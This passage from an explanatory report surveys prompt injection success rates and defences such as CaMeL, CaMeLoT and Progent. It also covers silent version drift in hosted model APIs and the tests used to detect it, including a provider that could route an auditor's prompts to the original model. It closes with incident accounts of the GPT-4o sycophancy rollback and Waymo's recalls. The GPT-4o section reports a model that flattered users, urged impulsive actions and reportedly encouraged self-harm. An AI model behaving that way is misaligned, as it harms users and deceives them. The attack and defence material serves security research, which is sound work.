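| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

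With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 are lower, probably because nearly every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others an attack succeeded early. The results for Opus 4.6 differ so much between the two settings that a single "prompt injection score" for a model would be of very little use to a buyer.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was less than half the 5.5% of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). These results are the best evidence that training can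 make successful prompt injection rare. A shop whose agent can only look up parcels might reasonably accept that level of protection.

A long run of failed attacks does not show that a boundary holds, because it may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right attack. As with the test for a leaked address, 129 failures in a row only put a likely ceiling on the success rate, here about 2.3%, and only for attacks like those tested. One successful attack is enough to prove that a boundary fails, and real attackers look for the input that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how much the success rate can rise when they do.

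### Permission checks outside the model

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that assumes an attacker may fool the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. In the shop, it might go like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to refund the order that a customer's email is about. One model reads this request, but never the email, and writes a short program: read the email, find the order number, refund that order.
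2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an order number.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the refund, a policy in ordinary code checks the action and the tags. The shop's policy might allow refunds only on the sender's own orders, and only to the card that paid.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The instruction can still change the order number that the second model returns. If the new number is for another customer's order, the policy blocks the refund. If it is for a different order by the same sender, the refund goes through unless the shop also wrote a rule about which orders qualify.

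A sandbox is a coarser control than CaMeL because it limits what the whole agent can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse a particular message because of where its contents came from.

CaMeL's drawbacks are moderate. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded.

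CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, adds a check before the program runs. CaMeL judges each action as it arises, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as "if the agent opens a complaint, it must later resolve it or pass it on". CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, CaMeLoT returns that path to the first model, which rewrites the program. For rules of this kind, the check gives a stronger result than an attack test, because it covers every path in the diagram and not only the ones a tester tried. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules and the diagram, and the diagram can be conservative enough that the check blocks some safe programs.

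Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the programs. CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51. Both blocked the same 17 tasks, so the policies stopped a good deal of legitimate work. Another 22 failed under both systems because the program didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. In a separate test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

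Adding checks to an existing agent can hurt its performance more. Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent, which compares each tool call with a list of permissions, on a small open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent also completed only 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds its security tools on this approach, though they acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. Progent is also vulnerable because a language model writes its permissions.

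Other designs have done well in narrower tests. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) fixes the policy before the model sees any untrusted text and prevents the model from generating actions outside that policy. When each task had a correct policy, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker knew about the defence, but the agent completed moderately fewer tasks in three of four areas. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports no successful attacks and no drop in tasks completed, but it ran only five trials per setting. When a warning in the prompt replaced the policy check, all five attacks succeeded.

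Repeated attempts also help an attacker less when the check is ordinary code. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that a persistent attacker will eventually get past defences inside a model, whereas repeated attacks on a sound check outside it succeed only where the policy wrongly permits the action. If the shop's policy forbids refunds to a new card, such a check will refuse the request however often the attacker repeats it.

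Some jobs don't fit these designs well. An employee may want the agent to read an email and, if it asks for a meeting, put the meeting in the calendar, so a stranger's text has to trigger the action. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* warns that too many approval requests tire reviewers out, and proposes a fixed limit on how many the agent may send. The tags can also be wrong, because these systems usually trust whatever the user types, and users paste in text from elsewhere. If an email leads the agent to write a false summary, it causes harm even though there is no action for the policy to block.

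## Measurements of whether a version name fixes behaviour

Suppose the shop tests its chatbot against prompt injection in March and writes "passed" next to the model's name. In April the model still has the same name. With most of its other software, the shop could assume that the March result still holds.

### What a version number and a hash guarantee

The shop can compare hashes to confirm that its copy of the order system is the build everyone else has. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function. The program's instructions determine most of what it does, so identical copies should behave the same way if their settings and data match.

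Hashing works equally well on a file of weights, but the weights are only one of the things that determine an answer. A service's answers follow a probability distribution

p(answer | question; θ, s, T, c),

where θ is the weights, s the system prompt, T the sampling settings, and c everything about how the computation runs, such as its numerical precision and the load on the server. A hash of the weights fixes θ and nothing else. Customers of a hosted model can't check even that, because the provider never gives them the file. They see only a name, and the provider decides what it refers to.

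### The same weights, served differently

A customer asks on day 35 whether she can still return her shoes. Suppose the model gives the token "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of 2. The serving system turns the scores z into probabilities with

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a sampling setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the chatbot gives the wrong answer, "Yes", 27% of the time. At T = 0.5, it does so 12% of the time, and at T = 0 the system always picks the highest score, so the answer is always "No". A provider that raised the default from 0.5 to 1 would more than double the errors without touching the weights.

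A new system prompt changes the scores themselves. If the shop adds "be as generous to customers as you can", the score for "Yes" might rise to 3.5, and the chatbot would then be wrong even at T = 0. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three occasions in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

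Providers can also save money by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Suppose three weights of 0.34, 0.34 and −0.66 add up to give "No" a lead of 0.02. Rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, and "Yes" now leads by 0.1. In a real model, most answers stay the same after rounding, but those that were nearly tied may change. Rounded weights normally make a new file with a new hash. But some serving software rounds the weights only when it loads them, so the stored file still matches the original hash.

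Server load can also change the answer a customer gets. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size can depend on how many people are using the service at that moment. The fastest order for the additions depends on the size of the batch, and the order can change the total because computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

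In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that batch size was the main cause of such variation. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The AI company asked a 235-billion-weight model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

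To fix this, the company rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar fix in SGLang, a program for serving models. Providers can therefore remove this kind of variation if they accept a slower service. The fix doesn't guarantee the same answers on different hardware or after a software update, and a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

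### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift tested models that are now long out of date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The study's own data support the objection that the fall partly reflects changes in how the model responded and the design of the test. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June GPT-4 called 99.7% of them composite, which scores about 50% whatever the model's ability. It had also mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without the request to reason step by step, the gap between the versions was about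 9 percentage points instead of 33. An answer passed the coding test only if the code ran exactly as the model returned it, and formatting mistakes had become more common by June.

The objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but weaker against the study's more general warning, since a company whose software inserted GPT-4's code directly into a program would have had a real regression. However, the study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered as separate snapshots, so it measured the effects of an update and is not evidence that a model changed under a fixed version name.

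### Endpoints that changed under one name

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes directly. They monitored endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model from a particular provider. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. They then compared adjacent periods of 24 requests using

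S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in each period and n is the number of tokens. They counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

A one-letter prompt can reveal a change to a model because most changes to the weights affect its output on unrelated inputs, as the interference formula predicts. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The table lists four of the ten providers.

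| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Each provider chooses how to serve these models, so their behaviour can change even though the published weights stay the same.

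In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. They developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The method finds prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place, so that repeated requests at temperature zero return both. A tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the answers. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Only one of these had a public explanation, a changelog entry from the provider Together AI saying that it had redirected the name of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

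These methods are so sensitive that they may detect changes no customer would notice. Studies of behaviour are closer to what customers care about, but harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. However, the provider can point that name at updated versions, and none of the drift studies the paper reviews gives the smallest change it could have detected. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also reports drift under an unchanged model identifier, and treats the date of each test as part of what was tested.

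Answers can also change from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items every day in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from two runs on the same day. The extra difference was small, at 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions, and the election campaign may have increased it.

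### Comparing a service with the published weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run them and compare the answers with those from a commercial service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Send the same prompts, about 25 of them, to the service and to a copy of the published weights, and collect around ten answers per prompt from each.
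2. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sources: average similarity within the reference answers, plus average similarity within the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the reference weights. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of these, conclude that the service differs.

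Suppose two answers from the same source match at 60% of positions on average. If the service runs the published weights faithfully, answers from different sources also match at about 60%, and the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If answers from different sources match at 55%, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.1.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those Meta's weights produced at both full precision and the commonly used 16-bit precision. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the outputs. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the team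 did not share its results with any provider before publication.

A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. In the study's coding test, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A pass doesn't prove that a service matches the official model either, because it covers only the samples tested, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns. That paper used the same test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with a more heavily rounded copy of a small model. About 72 requests were enough to detect this with a well-chosen prompt, but with another prompt the signal was too weak to distinguish from false alarms.

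Auditors must also decide which differences to allow. Honest providers choose different temperatures and system prompts, and some penalise repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by calculating how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It adjusts one temperature to fit the whole set of answers, then counts those that remain far too surprising. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider swapped in another model for 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the researchers made Gao's test tolerate the same honest variation, it never detected the main substitutes they tried at the 10% rate. However, in one setting *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

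A customer checking whether she got the model she paid for should prefer a test that still passes when only the sampling temperature changes. That test is probably unsuitable for a regulator who approved the chatbot's behaviour, because the temperature change could double the number of wrong answers about returns.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in its serving systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. In a statement that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server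 load.

The faults overlapped. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened on 29 August, according to the company notice in Willison (2025), *Anthropic status*. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, citing Anthropic's account, report that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic ran the service on three hardware platforms, which made the service harder to keep consistent.

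Two customers could therefore have used the same model name on the same afternoon and received answers of different quality, depending on which server handled the request. A tester whose requests all went to unaffected servers would have found nothing wrong. Reinstalling earlier weights would not have helped, because the weights did not cause the problem. The explanation is Anthropic's own, but it is more credible because it admits in detail to problems that the company had taken weeks to find.

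### Better version records

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever part of the system it comes from. A behavioural changelog would also report what the change did. An entry for the shop's chatbot might read: "3 April, new system prompt; wrong answers about returns fell from 2% to 0.1%; refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%." The shop could then decide which of its own tests to repeat. The log would still omit effects that nobody measured and faults that the provider hadn't noticed.

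Providers already offer dated snapshots, which are releases with the date in the name and a promise that the name won't be pointed at a different model. The 2025 monitoring found no change in OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshot of 6 August 2024 between June and December 2025, so such promises can hold for months. But a snapshot protects customers only until the provider retires it. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-weight chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, and nearly half of the changes were declines. The shop should therefore treat a newer snapshot as a new purchase and repeat its tests.

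For open-weight models, the developer can sign the hash of the weights with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can then check that it came from the developer unaltered. The signature isn't evidence that the model is safe, since a dishonest developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor. It also doesn't help customers of a hosted model, who need proof that the signed weights produced the answers they received. Cryptographers can construct such proofs, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one method took several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Other methods need less computation but still require the provider's cooperation.

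Many open-weight models are altered copies of other models. Developers make them by fine-tuning a model, rounding its weights, or merging two models by averaging their weights, for example θ = ½θ_A + ½θ_B. A record of descent would list the hashes of the parent models, the operation and its settings, and any data used. If someone found a backdoor in model A, users could search these records for models derived from A. Regulators could also use the records when deciding whether a modified model counts as new.

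Auditors can check some of these records exactly. Rounding and averaging are simple arithmetic, so an auditor with the parent files and the same software can repeat the operation and compare hashes. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which examines non-working reduced-precision files in public registries, cites a study that tried to recreate reduced-precision files bit for bit from the publishers' originals. Fine-tuning is much harder to check this way because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights.

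### Why outside tests can't identify the cause

An auditor who sees only the text cannot distinguish some causes from others. In the shoes example, where the scores were 3 and 2, halving the temperature changes the probabilities exactly as retraining the model to double every score would, because the formula depends only on z/T. The auditor could not learn which the provider had done, however many questions they asked. Other causes leave different traces in principle, but the auditor would need to know what each trace looks like for that model, and several causes may act at once.

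Intent is even harder to establish. A provider might serve rounded weights to save money, or because an engineer loaded the wrong file. A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's repeated one-letter prompts and send them to the original model, although inconsistencies elsewhere might expose the deception.

The provider's deployment logs would normally show whether the system behind a version name had changed, since they record which weights, prompts and software each server was running. In mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

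## Incident reports on failed fixes, rollbacks and withdrawn models

In most of the experiments on patching, researchers planted the faults themselves. Companies also have to fix, roll back and withdraw systems that many people are using, and they or their regulators sometimes publish an account of what happened. A single account can prove that a kind of failure is possible, for example that an update can pass a company's tests and still be withdrawn. It can't show how often this happens, because companies rarely describe the updates that worked and may not disclose some that failed. Causes are even harder to establish, because the company usually holds the logs and decides what to publish, and it seldom repeats the events with one change left out to see whether the fault disappears.

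### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Four days later it began rolling the update back because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that evaluators outside the company found the model encouraging self-harm.

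OpenAI builds a model update from many small adjustments to post-training. Staff test the adjustments separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model. During part of the training, several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update contained changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

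Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose training scores a frank answer at 8 and a flattering one at 6. One change adds 1.2 points to the flattering answer and another adds 1.1. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 8.3 and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

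Programmers know this problem too, since two edits that work separately can break a program when merged. They test the merged program, and OpenAI did test the merged model. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the formal release tests measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

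The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and the update had also trained the model on those ratings. Because people often enjoy flattery, a model that had learned to please them at the expense of honesty could score well in both training and the trial. A test meant to reveal a faulty reward needs to measure something other than that reward.

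OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, watched early usage over the weekend, and then repaired the fault in two stages. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm because OpenAI could edit that text without replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault could reach a very large number of people.

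OpenAI's rollback is good evidence that rollback can work for a hosted model. OpenAI still had the old version, controlled every server that ran the new one, and noticed the fault within days. If any of these conditions had been missing, the rollback would have been slower or impossible. The rollback restored the old model, but it could not undo any decision a user had already made with the chatbot's encouragement, such as quitting a job.

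The UK government's code of practice calls for a "known good state" to return to, but the GPT-4o case suggests that a developer may only be able to offer a version known to be better than the one it withdrew. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", and said it was still testing new fixes for sycophancy after the rollback. An earlier version of a program may also contain bugs, but engineers can usually list the ones they know about. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it couldn't have looked up how sycophantic the previous version was.

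OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to invite volunteers to try some updates early. It also admitted that it hadn't properly announced the April update, because it had expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name. The new sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this fault but will do less to catch unfamiliar ones, and OpenAI accepts that its evaluations won't catch everything.

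OpenAI's account is candid but tentative about the cause. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part", and that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. It published no experiment retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. The evidence that the tests missed the fault is therefore much stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

### Users who want the old version

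OpenAI could reverse the April update easily in part because few people had come to depend on it. Users were more attached to GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that meant hundreds of thousands of people. Some protested again. Many liked the model's warmth, and some described it as a companion.

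The same attachment would make a late rollback difficult. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot's model in March, discovers a serious fault in December, and wants to go back. By then, its staff have rewritten the system prompt for the new model, its programmers have written code that depends on the new model's answer format, and regular customers have got used to the way it talks. Going back would cause new regressions, almost all of which the shop would have avoided by rolling back in the first week.

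Suppliers of ordinary software also have this problem, and some maintain old versions for years because customers' programs need them. But they can publish a list of the functions they intend to drop. A model's users may depend on a tone of voice or a habit of phrasing that nobody specified, so neither the developer nor the users can easily say in advance what a replacement has to preserve.

Dependence is especially awkward when people enjoy the fault. A developer who withdraws a flattering model may meet the strongest resistance from the users it flattered most. Although their protests are good evidence that the withdrawal does some harm, they are poor evidence that the model was good for them. A developer can soften a planned retirement by giving notice and running both versions for a period, but an emergency rollback leaves no time for either.

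### Waymo's school bus fix

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out the stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses. Waymo's driving system combines ordinary code with trained models, and the company hasn't distinguished between them in its public explanation of the fault. The case is therefore evidence about updates to a mixed system, but it can't show whether anything went wrong in the models' weights.

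Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The feature caused no known trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. That change came in a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After it, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

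The old feature became dangerous without anyone changing it. Sculley and colleagues at Google had warned ten years earlier that when one component's output changes, others that rely on it can go wrong. But the same thing happens in systems written entirely by hand, so the warning applies whether or not the new prediction method is a trained model.

Conditions for a fix were close to ideal. Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour and wrote a change that stopped the cars from ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped". Waymo released it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule, and by 17 November it had reached all 3,067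 affected vehicles. Waymo owned them all, so it had no customers to notify and no one could decline the update.

Waymo had therefore already finished the work described in the recall when it filed it on 10 December. The same had happened in May 2025, when it recalled 1,212 cars that might hit gates and chains, a problem it said an update had resolved the previous November. A recall of this sort is mainly a public record of a fix, and people can use that record to check whether the fix worked.

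In Austin, Texas, there were early signs that the hotfix might not have worked. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, describes a letter in which the city's school district listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the school year began. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Some of those five could have involved cars that had not yet received the hotfix, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials had also pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November, by which time every car had it.

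The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Waymo declined and said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time after sending a request for help to a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate, reconstructed the event from video and published its early findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

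The empty Waymo car was travelling towards the bus and stopped correctly. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop, four before the Waymo car and one after it.

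The hotfix could hardly have prevented this. It changed how the car weighed staying stopped against blocking a bus, but in this case the car had stopped, and a remote worker gave a wrong answer to its query about the signals. Developers often propose human review for cases in which a model is unsure, but no update to the car's software can stop a person from misreading a scene. A different design could limit the damage, for example by keeping the car stationary whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it may find other faults.

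### Did the fix fail?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a past recall was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. NHTSA will assess the remedy and try to find out what caused the later incidents. The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

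The fact that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks by 17 November, and NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period afterwards. If there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 14 in the next 28 weeks of school, 58% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 1.1 a week to 0.5. Those 14 incidents wouldn't show that the fix had done nothing, though a regulator could reasonably find them unacceptable.

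Outsiders cannot calculate the real rate because they know neither the number of incidents nor the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, and the public counts measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, in its recall filing | Citations for the behaviour in the recall, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
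| Austin school district | Illegal passes it had documented when it wrote to Waymo | 19 |
| Austin school district, reported by The Washington Times | Citations issued by 5 December 2025 | 20 |
| Atlanta public schools, reported by Claims Journal | Violations recorded | 6 |
| NHTSA, in its November 2026 query | Austin citations that it listed separately | 8 |

Incident counts also depend on how many incidents are recorded. The Austin bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. Education Week (2026) reported that Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, had no documented incidents around its school buses. The cars may have behaved better there, or fewer people may have recorded them. Some security videos also show human drivers passing buses alongside the Waymo cars, so a fair assessment would compare the cars' rate with that of human drivers on the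 same streets. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing contains no figures for them.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later changes may have fixed what the hotfix did not, but a lack of citations doesn't prove a lack of incidents. Waymo itself says the first event, in September 2025, led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

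At least three explanations fit the public evidence. The hotfix may not have fully corrected the fault Waymo described, other faults may have produced the same illegal pass, or remote workers may have given more wrong answers. More than one could be true. Waymo left the cause field blank in its recall filing but described the defect's mechanism in some detail.

The case shows that installing a fix on every vehicle can leave the dangerous behaviour in place. When a carmaker recalls a faulty brake part, the share of cars with the new part is a fair measure of progress, because the danger came from the old part. Waymo had installed its fix on every vehicle before it filed its recall. For a system whose behaviour depends on predictions, priorities and remote advice, a regulator also needs to measure how often the dangerous behaviour occurs after the update.

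### Restricting where the cars drive

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed, and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction covered all 3,791 vehicles in the recall and was only an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required an amended report describing it.

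A month later, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo again began by restricting where the vehicles could drive, this time on freeways, and promised a software update to help them detect and avoid the zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

These restrictions resemble the permission checks around an AI agent. If a road is marked as closed on the map, the car doesn't go there, even if it would have misjudged the water. The company can impose such a limit within hours because it doesn't have to correct the car's judgement first. Similarly, if the shop's chatbot began to promise refunds it shouldn't, the shop could switch off the refund tool that afternoon and take longer to fix the model.

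A restriction can fail if it doesn't cover the right cases. Waymo described the limits of 20 April as "additional", so it had presumably already restricted driving in some flood conditions, yet the car still encountered floodwater. The company also loses business while a restriction lasts. The Austin school district had asked for a restriction that would keep the cars off the road at school bus times. Waymo refused and relied on the hotfix, but later accepted restrictions for floods and freeways. The later recalls suggest that a regulator could ask for a restriction first and lift it once the company has shown that the permanent fix works.

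### Withdrawing a model from everyone

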